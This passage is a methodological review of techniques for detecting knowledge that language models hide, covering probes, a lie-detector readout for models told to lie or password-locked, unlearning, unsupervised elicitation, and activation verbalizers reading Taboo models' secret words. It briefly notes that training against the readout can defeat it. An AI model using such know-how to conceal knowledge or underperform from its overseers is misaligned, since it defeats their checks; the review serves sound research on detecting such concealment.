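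The full study covered three models and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each question. The probe beat three external scores for every model and every kind of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, which is equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

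### How much the probe may have added

The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, 500 of each kind, while the external scores involved no training. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts, so the probe can't simply have memorised the test answers, but it may still have learned what right answers to such questions look like.

The correct training examples were the model's default answers that exactly matched the answer key. The researchers got the wrong examples by sampling the model with a setting that makes its output much more random, so the two sets may differ in style as well as in truth. During the test, they added the key's answer to the candidates whenever the model had not produced it, which happened for 64% of questions. A probe that had learned the key's style would favour these added answers. This could account for part of the 9%, though nobody has measured how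 much.

A fairer comparison would train a second, external classifier on labelled answers to the same 2,000 questions, using only the text of each answer, its length and the model's probabilities for it. If the gap shrank from 40% to 10%, most of the original gap would have come from training on the labels.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show that such a comparison can change the result. They had small models write conclusions to logic problems and used probes to predict which conclusions were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUC of 0.82, while a classifier that saw only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, reached 0.95. These models often failed by writing fragments, so many mistakes were obvious from the text. A wrong name in *Inside-Out* is harder to spot, so surface features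 would probably explain less there.

In their main experiment, they asked models whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Qwen3 0.6B answered yes to all 1,200 items, half of which were invalid. A probe separated the valid items from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96. But comparing the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" reached 0.89 with no training, and shifting the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In signal detection terms, the model had some sensitivity but a strong bias towards answering yes. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores was less than 0.01.

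This doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question and so doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount. But this is still a good reason to compare any probe with the best available reading of the output before calling knowledge hidden.

Villuri and colleagues also ran the probe without the premises, much as a choices-only test leaves out the question. It scored 0.82, compared with 0.96 with the premises. Much of its success came from the conclusion alone, since negating a sentence often makes it less plausible. When the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones but with the roles swapped, removing the premises lowered the probe's score from 0.92 to 0.59.

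Probes for multiple-choice tests also need this control. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes probes that are trained on the correct answers and are consistently more accurate than the models themselves, and it treats a probe's success as knowledge in the model. But answer options alone can reveal a lot to a trained classifier, so some of the probes' advantage may come from the options.

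Another model can also provide the control. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations for a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that read a different model's activations often did as well as probes that read the target's own. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could make many correct predictions by detecting which questions were hard.

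When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the target's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on facts and none in mathematics. The activations therefore contain some information specific to the model's memory, but much less than the probe's overall accuracy suggests. This is a strict naive control, because the other model may also know the answer.

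### The concealed information test

Psychologists can use the concealed information test, which David Lykken introduced in 1959, to find out whether someone recognises a fact without asking them to admit it. An examiner presents the true detail of a crime among decoys and measures the suspect's bodily reactions, such as sweating. If a burglar took a watch, the examiner might mention a ring, a camera, a watch, a necklace and a radio. Someone who knows what the burglar took should react most strongly to the watch.

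An innocent person can't tell the true detail from the decoys, so they should react most strongly to it only one time in five. With six such questions, they would react most strongly to all six true details about once in 15,600 tests.

These odds hold only if the true detail doesn't stand out, as a diamond necklace would among cheap household items. The examiner can test for this by showing the list to people who know nothing about the crime, as is done with mock witnesses for a line-up. The true detail must also be secret, because the test detects recognition, and an innocent person who read about the watch in a newspaper will recognise it too.

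### Reading recognition from a model

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the test to find answers that a model is hiding. The method works like this:

1. Ask the model multiple-choice questions with no pressure to hide anything, and keep those it gets right.
2. For each of these questions, save the activations at the end of every option.
3. Subtract the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one.
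4. Average these differences over all the questions. The result is the item-contrast direction, w.
5. On a new question, give each option the score x·w, where x is its activations, and pick the highest.

If each option had only two activations, the right option's might be (3, 1) and the wrong ones' (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The wrong options average (1, 1), and subtracting that from the right option's activations gives (2, 0). If this were the final direction, an option at (4, 0) on a new question would score 8 and beat one at (2, 5), which would score 4.

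Dingeto told eight models to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The readout picked the right option for 70% to 87% of the questions whose answers the models knew, compared with 28% to 40% of the others (chance is 25%). It also picked the right option 93% and 90% of the time on two models that Hofstätter and colleagues had locked, one with a password and one by circuit-breaking.

Dingeto describes the method as needing no labelled collection of truths, because the labels are the model's own correct answers. But someone needs an answer key to tell which of the model's answers are correct. The method does need very few labels. Ten questions were enough for 82% on Gemma 2 9B, and ten labels with four possible values contain at most 20 bits. They can't have taught the readout the answers to hundreds of other questions, though they could have taught it a simple rule such as choosing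 the longest option. (A version that finds the direction without labels did almost as well, and label-free probes have problems of their own.)

A probe can also take a shortcut when the model lies. If there are only two options and the model always picks the wrong one, the probe can find the right answer by detecting the model's choice and selecting the other. One such probe scored 98.5%, but fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on lies. The item-contrast readout passed the same check.

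The direction also affects the model's choices. When Dingeto added it to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Training a model specifically against the readout can make the readout fail.

### Does sorting questions by success bias the baseline?

The readout's score on questions the model doesn't know is supposed to serve as a baseline, showing how well the readout does without knowledge. In Dingeto's strictest version, a question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly in every order of the options, and as unknown otherwise. Selecting the baseline questions by the model's own success can bias the baseline.

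Suppose a model knows none of the answers to 1,000 questions and always chooses the option that sounds most plausible, regardless of the order of the options. It is right 400 times, so the tester counts 400 questions as "known" and 600 as "unknown". A readout that detects only which option sounds most plausible will be right on all of the "known" questions and none of the "unknown" ones, so the tester will see perfect recognition and a baseline of zero even though the model knew none of the answers.

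An opposite bias raises the baseline. If a model answers a question correctly in three orders out of four, it probably knows something, but the question still counts as unknown. The two biases can cancel out. Suppose the readout scores 85% on the partly known questions. A baseline of 34% could then mean that 15% of the questions are partly known and the readout scores at chance on the rest, or that 25% are partly known and it scores 17% on the rest, well below chance.

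Dingeto's figures suggest that both effects occur. The baseline was usually above 25%, but it was 21% in one experiment on a Gemma model trained to hide its answers. In that experiment, the readout scored 82% on the known questions, and a classifier given only the text of the options scored 30%. A stronger text-only model would probably do better, as Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen did on MMLU with 39%, but a score of 39% would still leave a gap of more than 40 points. So the sorting does bias the baseline, though probably not by enough to explain the main result. The bias matters much more when the readout scores only slightly above the baseline.

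One way around this is to sort the questions by whether the relevant fact appears in the training data instead of by the model's success. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of models' answers and activations rarely check what the model saw in training. Where the training data are public, a tester could compare facts that appear in them with equally guessable facts that don't.

Invented facts allow a cleaner test. The tester makes up 200 facts, fine-tunes the model on 100 of them chosen at random, and runs the readout on all 200. Because the choice is random, the score on the untaught half is an unbiased baseline. The result may not hold for facts from a model's original training, which is also a limitation of Deeb and Roger's test with invented birthdays.

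### When the readout finds nothing but fine-tuning does

Dingeto also tested the readout after unlearning. RMU, which disrupts a model's activations on a chosen subject, lowered recognition in Gemma 2 9B from 85% to 39%, against a baseline of 35% for unknown questions. In another run that targeted only cybersecurity, recognition fell to 34% on that subject but remained at 68% for biology, so the readout was still working. Dingeto takes the low recognition as evidence that the knowledge is gone rather than suppressed.

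But Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning on other facts to recover most of the facts that unlearning had hidden. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some knowledge back, but counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it. By that definition, a fact can count as erased while it is still in the model's weights.

The results are compatible because a readout examines activations, while fine-tuning changes weights. If unlearning stops the model from retrieving a fact, the fact never reaches the activations, and no probe can find it there. Fine-tuning may restore retrieval. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the fact was available but not accessible. According to *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe's success gives a lower bound on what activations carry, if the tester compares it with a suitable baseline. A probe's failure doesn't set an upper bound on what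 the activations carry, and it is even weaker evidence about what the weights contain.

The wording of the questions can also hide knowledge. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with models that never learned the facts. Many of the unlearned models matched the others on the phrasings used in the unlearning, but on new phrasings the unlearned models typically assigned the facts about 17 times as much probability as the others did. If a readout finds nothing, researchers should therefore try it on paraphrases before concluding that the fact is gone.

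The natural control for the fine-tuning is a model retrained from scratch without the facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten material when they train on separate, harmless data. Ideally, a retrained model would not do this. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar recovery in networks that had learned logical clauses. Training on unrelated clauses brought back an erased one, and the weight changes largely reversed those made by the erasure. This suggests that the new training undid the erasure rather than supplying the clause.

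A retrained model is just as useful when a probe does find something. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), image classifiers that had unlearned one class of picture never or almost never named it correctly. Probes could still pick it out 70% to 83% of the time after four of the unlearning methods. But the probes had trained on labelled pictures of that class and could have learned to recognise it from features that the network uses for other classes, so only the excess over a network retrained without the class is evidence that something survived. Two other methods brought the figure down to 49% and 54%, closer to the retrained network's.

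Combining the two methods would show whether Dingeto's silent readout means absence. The tester would run the readout on an unlearned model, fine-tune the model on half of the facts, and run the readout again on the other half. A model that had never learned any of the facts would go through the same steps. The results might look like this:

| Model | Readout before fine-tuning | Readout afterwards, on the other facts |
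|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 39% | 80% |
| Never learned the facts | 35% | 37% |

These results mean that the facts were in the unlearned model's weights all along and the first readout missed them. If both models stayed near 37%, the evidence that unlearning had removed the facts would be much stronger, although it might have hidden each fact separately. If both rose to 80%, the fine-tuning would have supplied the answers, perhaps because the two halves of the facts were not independent.

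## Probes trained without labels

A probe trained without labels never sees a correct answer, so the hope is that whatever it gets right comes from the model. Such probes would also be useful for questions that people can't answer and so can't label. But a tester can still supply information without labels, and the probe may pick up some feature other than truth.

### How contrast-consistent search works

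The best-known method is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no:

1. Write out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both statements through the model and save the activations at the end of each.
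3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This step, called normalisation, is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe to turn the activations into a probability that the statement is true. Call this p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement.
5. To answer a question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

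Training makes the sum of two losses as small as possible:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 50%, so the confidence loss is lower when one of the probabilities is near zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.04, and the probe's answer is "yes" with a probability of 85%. A probe that always outputs 50% has a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.25.

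Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Their probe, trained without labels, averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of the question sets.

They also started the prompt with absurd answers to other questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80% to 71%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so although the probe seemed to find knowledge that the model was no longer expressing, the extra text may just have confused the model.

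### Other features that satisfy the losses

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can get zero on both losses by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero, even though the probe uses no information about cats or mammals.

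The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce this probe. A linear probe can use only features that are easy to read from the activations, and a count of letters probably isn't one. In practice, the result depends on which readable feature is most prominent, so Farquhar and colleagues added some features of their own.

In one experiment, researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of them had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", and did so perfectly.

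Next, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though the prompt had described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may only be detecting whether a statement's last word matches Alice's, rather than what the model thinks she believes. If Alice says "positive", the statement ending in "positive" matches and the other one doesn't, which is enough to satisfy both losses.

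Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. The prompt gave examples in which Alice answered wrongly whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. It then presented a new text without her opinion. When that text was about a company, almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so a tester who trained just one could have got either result.

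The two losses may not matter much. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which doesn't use them and takes the direction in which the differences between paired statements vary most. Its accuracy averaged 70.1%, about one point lower than with the losses. Both methods seem to find the most prominent difference between paired statements, and in ordinary test questions that difference is often truth.

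A probe can find the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make errors in certain contexts. Probes on their middle layers, including some trained without labels, still tended to find the right answers in those contexts.

### Professors, politics and questions without answers

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for more realistic distractions than the word "Banana" at the end of a text. Besides contrast-consistent search and PCA, they tested "bootstrapped" prompting, which repeatedly uses a model's own predictions as examples, and probes trained with labels on the easy task of comparing numbers.

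The three baselines were a plain prompt without examples, a prompt whose examples had random labels, and an untrained probe with random weights. A method has to beat these before its score can be attributed to its training.

In one test, a model had to say which of two solutions to a school maths problem was more correct. Canavan and colleagues then added a sentence saying that a professor had given the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. The scores of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks, usually changed the score by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Models often defer to a stated opinion in their replies, and here one also misled methods that read their activations.

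As a remedy, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the pairs of activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with the professor, but it made no appreciable difference.

The next test used political statements, in which political leaning was already a distraction. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are unrelated. The prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, but the methods' answers agreed more with the labels for political leaning. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions, and these failed on a similar test with offensive comments. Asking about factual correctness in the prompt was therefore not enough to make most methods pick out that feature.

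Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and put the opinions in the middle. They measured this, using equal shares of both, as

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

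Suppose half the maths solutions score +1 and half score −1, while every opinion scores 0. The variance of the maths scores is 1 and the variance of all the scores is ½, so the relative confidence is 100%. If the opinions are also split between +1 and −1, the relative confidence is 50%. No method that lacked labels for the task reached 60%.

The methods failed in different ways. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that some had learned to tell maths from politics, while bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every liberal answer as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of maths and politics is artificial, but a tester who saw only the confident scores might have mistaken those opinions for facts the model knew.

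### Which end of the direction means "true"

Contrast-consistent search sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is the true one. A probe that gets every question wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues used the test answers to choose between the groups, calculating accuracy with each group treated as true and reporting the higher figure. Canavan and colleagues also used the test answers, choosing the end of the probe's scale that gave the higher AUC.

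Choosing whichever of the probe's two ends scores better takes one bit of information from the test labels, as Roger (2023) notes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. For a probe that guesses at random, this choice makes little difference. On 400 questions, it would raise the average score from 50% to about 52%.

But if true and false statements produce very different activations, almost any probe with random weights will partly separate them. One random probe might score 25% and another 75%, for an average of 50%. Reversing the first probe's answers raises its score to 75%, which makes the average 75% too. Roger found roughly that average for untrained probes on some of the easier sets of questions.

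If contrast-consistent search scores 95% on such a set, its training has added about 20 of the 45 points above chance. Burns fairly points out in a reply to Roger that this would still cut the errors to a fifth. The random probe shows how well a probe can do without learning anything, so it is a different control from selectivity, which depends on how well a probe can learn meaningless labels.

Choosing whichever end scores better can also hide the fact that a probe has found the wrong feature. Suppose a probe detects only political leaning, and a test contains 100 left-wing statements, 40 of them true, and 100 right-wing statements, 60 of them true. The probe scores 40% if the tester counts the left-wing end as "true", and 60% if the tester counts the right-wing end as "true". The 60% score looks like weak knowledge of the facts.

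Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell, without any labels, which of a probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them should be false, so joining them with "and" should produce a false statement. The group that the probe assigns to the joined statement is then the false one. This works only if the probe has found truth and the model can judge joined statements. Burns and colleagues did not use this method to calculate their results.

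A simpler method is to use 20 easy questions that are not in the test. If the probe puts 18 of the 20 correct answers at the same end, that end means "true". If it puts 11 at one end and 9 at the other, it probably isn't detecting truth.

### Choosing the statements, the prompt and the layer

Contrast-consistent search also depends on which statements the tester chooses. If the answer to every training question is yes, all the "Yes" statements are true and all the "No" statements are false. Subtracting each group's average should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the yes and no answers, which they could do only because they had the labels.

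Canavan and colleagues trained probes on unbalanced sets of maths solutions, using contrast-consistent search and PCA. Both methods did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, as expected. When trained only on incorrect ones, they did at least as well as with a balanced set, which the argument about averages can't explain.

In a more practical test, the methods had to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sets in which at least 99% of the sequences were safe. No method that relied on these sets or on prompting alone had an AUC above 0.75. The probe trained on labelled number comparisons reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, so a few labels from an unrelated task were more useful than many examples without labels.

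Results also depend on the prompt. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues got better results from their largest model after adding an instruction to interpret each question literally. They see no principled way to choose between such prompts, and a tester who picks the one with the higher accuracy is again using the correct answers.

The same is true of the layer. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where contrast-consistent search scored highest on the original maths problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports results for contrast-consistent search at its best layer, using whichever end of the probe scored better. The method scored 67% on maths solutions, 63% on TruthfulQA, and 53% on choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

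The last figure may come entirely from picking the best result. If 20 independent probes were useless, and each was scored in whichever direction gave the higher accuracy on 933 pairs of replies, the best would score between 53% and 54% on average. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so choosing among 20 of them would raise the score less, but 53% is still very weak evidence that the probe found anything.

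The best layer to probe can also depend on the prompt. Roger found that adding "That's right!" after the answer made contrast-consistent search much less accurate on the last layer of the model GPT-J. With such additions, the method was more accurate eight layers before the last. A tester should therefore choose the prompt and the layer together, using questions that are not in the test.

### Internal coherence maximization

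*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces a different approach, called internal coherence maximization. It has the model label a set of examples so that the labels make sense together, and then uses them to train or prompt the model. The score for a set of labels is

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum, over all examples, of the log probability the model gives to an example's label when the other labelled examples are in the prompt. The number α sets how much weight this sum gets relative to contradictions, which are pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as the rule that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right.

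There are too many possible sets of labels to try, so the search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. It can also return to earlier examples and correct their labels.

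Models fine-tuned on the resulting labels scored 77.0% on maths solutions and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for models fine-tuned on correct labels. On choosing the better reply, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on people's labels.

People still have to describe the task and supply the rules. When the researchers removed the rules from the comparison of replies, the search almost always gave every example the same label. But nobody needs the test answers to decide which end means "true", because the labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned.

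### What the sun poems can show

The scores were so close to those from correct labels that the researchers suspected they had trained on the correct labels by accident. They repeated the experiment on other data and ran it from a file without the labels, and one of them reproduced the results with separate code.

The test with the invented preference for poems that mention the sun also helps to rule out a leak of the correct labels. If the method had been using those labels, it should have done well on the poems, but it did no better than guessing. The result also shows that the search and the rule against contradictions can't produce correct labels by themselves. This control could still have missed a mistake that affected only the other data files.

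The results on the poems are much weaker evidence that high scores elsewhere come from knowledge of the truth, because the method could have found another prominent feature that happens to match the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, for example, it might have learned to prefer answers that sound cautious. Chandak and colleagues found that the answer options in a revised version of that test revealed a great deal about the correct answer by themselves. A method that relied on cautious wording could do well on TruthfulQA and still have to guess on the poems.

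The failure on the poems also doesn't show that the model lacked the relevant information. The model could surely tell which poem mentioned the sun, but its instructions were only to say which poem was better. A method without labels can miss something that a model represents well if nothing directs the method towards it.

To find out whether a method has learned the wrong feature, the tester needs questions on which that feature and the truth disagree. In the test with the professor, the tester could report the accuracy separately for the questions he got right and the ones he got wrong. Two probes might give these results:

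| Probe | Professor right | Professor wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 15% | 55% |
| Second | 56% | 54% | 55% |

The first probe mostly follows the professor, while the second detects very little. Their overall scores are the same, so the difference shows only in the separate figures. The tester still needs some questions with known answers and has to think of the competing feature in advance.

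## Models that describe another model's activations in words

A probe outputs a number for the one property it was built to detect, while a verbalizer can answer many different questions in words. An investigator can ask a verbalizer what the model is hiding without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. But a verbalizer can also draw on its own training to write a plausible answer to almost any question, so it is harder to tell whether an answer comes from the model's activations.

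### How activations get into a second model

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run the target model on a text and save its activations from one layer. They then write a prompt for the verbalizer that contains one question mark for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The question marks are placeholders. At each one, while the verbalizer processes the prompt, they add the target's activation v to the verbalizer's own activation h:

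new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two activations. The formula rescales v to the length of h, keeping its direction, and adds the result to h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), its direction is (0, 1), so the new activation is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The verbalizer then writes its answer in the usual way.

The verbalizer is normally a copy of the target, because different models represent the same things differently. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. Ministral answered at most 20% of questions correctly in each of six categories, while a copy of Llama answered between 41% and 84% correctly.

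Patchscopes, the simplest method, uses a copy of the model with no additional training. The researcher inserts a single activation from the original into a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the copy completes the sentence.

LatentQA trains the copy to answer questions about activations it receives, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The activations come from conversations in which a hidden instruction tells an assistant how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate.

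Karvonen and colleagues add two more kinds of training for their activation oracles, which train on about a million examples in all. The oracles learn to answer yes-or-no questions about texts and to predict the words just before or after the saved activations. Predicting the earlier words directly trains them to recover the text that the target read.

Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the other copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward. They measure success as

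variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the description explains 70% of the variance. The autoencoders reached 60% to 80%.

Before this training, the verbalizer learned to imitate another model's summaries of the text, because without this step it produced nonsense. Imitating summaries alone explained 30% to 40% of the variance, so a verbalizer that has only learned to summarise what the target read can reach about half of the final score.

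### Where a verbalizer's answer can come from

Suppose the target is given the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer outputs that he comes from Pakistan. The target may have learned this fact, and its activations may contain it. Or the activations may contain only the name. The verbalizer can then recover the name, which researchers call text inversion, and use its own knowledge of names to guess the country, as anyone who saw the sentence could.

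If the verbalizer is an exact copy of the target, both have the same knowledge. Someone who only wants to know what the target has learned may not mind which copy the answer comes from, though asking the target directly would be easier. The source matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the target was representing when it read the sentence. It also matters when the target has learned something since the copy was made, because that newer knowledge is often what an investigator is looking for.

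### A test that needs only the text

Li and colleagues compared verbalizers with a model without access to activations. They used questions from earlier research, about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw the text and the question. Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, the trained verbalizer scored 61% and the text-only model 68%.

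The verbalizers may still have used the target's knowledge. The target, the verbalizer and the text-only model were all versions of the same model and had learned the same currencies, so they would tend to give the same answers whether or not the verbalizer used that knowledge. The test therefore can't show where a verbalizer's answers came from, and a high score on it is no evidence that a verbalizer reads anything more than the text.

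Next they tested whether text inversion was possible by training a copy of Llama to rebuild a text from all the activations the text produced at one layer. In one example it reproduced "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" exactly. Another model, given only a single activation, recovered the sentence but got the date wrong. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions using the texts rebuilt from a full layer and again averaged 64%. Text inversion is therefore enough to explain the trained verbalizer's score, although the experiment doesn't show that the verbalizer worked this way.

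### PersonaQA: facts about invented people

To separate the sources, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of facts about 72 invented people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. The researchers fine-tuned the target on 500 biographies and interviews for each person but didn't train the verbalizer on these facts. Then they gave the target only "My name is" and a person's name, and had the verbalizer read the target's activations.

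They made three versions. In one, the attributes fit the names. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the last they invented both the names and the attributes. These are the trained verbalizer's scores for country, with Llama:

| Facts taught to the target | Example | Verbalizer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | Mohammad Aziz, France | 3% |
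| Invented names and attributes | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria | 0% |

The best evidence comes from marking the answers in the shuffled version against the original, unshuffled facts, which gave the verbalizer a score of 94%. It was naming the country that fitted the person's name, even though the researchers had taught the target a different one. Oddly, this was higher than the 72% for the target that had learned the fitting countries. The target may have contributed to the stereotype, since it also started out as Llama, but the verbalizer clearly wasn't reporting what the target had learned about these people.

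The score of zero on invented attributes is weaker evidence, because the verbalizer had to write "Veloria", a word it had never seen, to answer correctly. It might have failed to do that even if it read the activations well.

The facts may not have reached the activations, either. The target had learned many of them, since it correctly completed 86% of sentences about the invented countries and 50% to 92% of those about the other attributes. But reading someone's name doesn't necessarily make a model retrieve that person's favourite board game, and a verbalizer, like a probe, can't report a fact that stays in the target's weights. In a related test with about ten possible values for each attribute, a probe trained on labelled activations averaged only 25% accuracy.

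### A verbalizer that knows more than the target

In the reverse test, Li and colleagues taught the verbalizer facts about invented people and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learned those facts. A verbalizer that only translated activations should have scored zero. The one trained on LatentQA scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes scored between 24% and 50%.

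The target had never seen words like "Zephyrball", so the verbalizer must have supplied all these correct answers. It may have guessed some of them, rather than recovering each name and remembering the facts about that person. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a verbalizer that had learned only the list of sports would guess the right one at least 10% of the time. If some values were more common than others, it could do better by favouring those.

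The Patchscopes scores are even harder to interpret because the researchers inserted the activation into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and counted the question as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer, which is best-of-N scoring with an answer key. If the outputs named five different sports at random out of ten, half of the questions would count as correct on average. If each of Llama's 32 layers independently produced a random sport, the score would be 1 − 0.9³², or 97%.

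The same scoring had already produced a misleading result on the shuffled facts. Patchscopes got 24% for sport and 27% for board game, significantly more than a text-only model with one attempt. A text-only model with as many attempts as Patchscopes got 19% for both.

The trained verbalizer, which gave a single answer, averaged 27% over the six attributes when the target knew nothing, and 24% in a similar test where the target knew the facts. The comparison is rough because in the second test the verbalizer had learned about people other than those in the questions. Still, these scores don't suggest that the target's knowledge helped.

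### Facts that only the target had

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their activation oracles. They invented their own set of 100 people with shuffled attributes and again gave the target only a name. On the open models, the oracles' accuracy rose to about 14%, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, and the additional training data made no clear difference there. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, so they could not have learned the facts themselves.

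This suggests that verbalizers can extract some facts absent from the text, but 5% may be too low a baseline. A trained oracle may have learned to give common answers like "pizza" or "football" where an untrained model would produce rambling text, and those answers will sometimes be right. A better baseline would be the same oracle reading activations from the original model, which was not trained on the facts.

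More convincing evidence comes from models trained to give hints about a secret word, which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) call Taboo models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They fine-tuned each model on 300 conversations in which an assistant gives hints about its word, which doesn't appear in the training data or the prompt. They mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations, because training on a single topic can make a model's activations unrealistically easy to read. To check that a model had learned its secret, they asked it for hints about a word of its choice, and it gave hints about the secret word.

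The hints can still reveal the word to these models. If a model writes that its word shines at night and causes tides, a verbalizer can recover that text and guess "moon". The activations should therefore come from a text without hints.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained three copies of each of four open models. Each copy learned to hide a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). All the copies then received the same messages, none of which contained any of these words. Autoencoders trained on the original models described the activations at each position in the text. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions in these messages, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

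The three copies read the same text, and the same verbalizer described them, so the information that changed the word must have come from the targets rather than from the text or the verbalizer's knowledge. This is the clearest demonstration that a verbalizer can report something specific to the target, at least when fine-tuning has made one word important throughout the model's conversations. Individual facts about a hundred people are probably much harder to read from activations.

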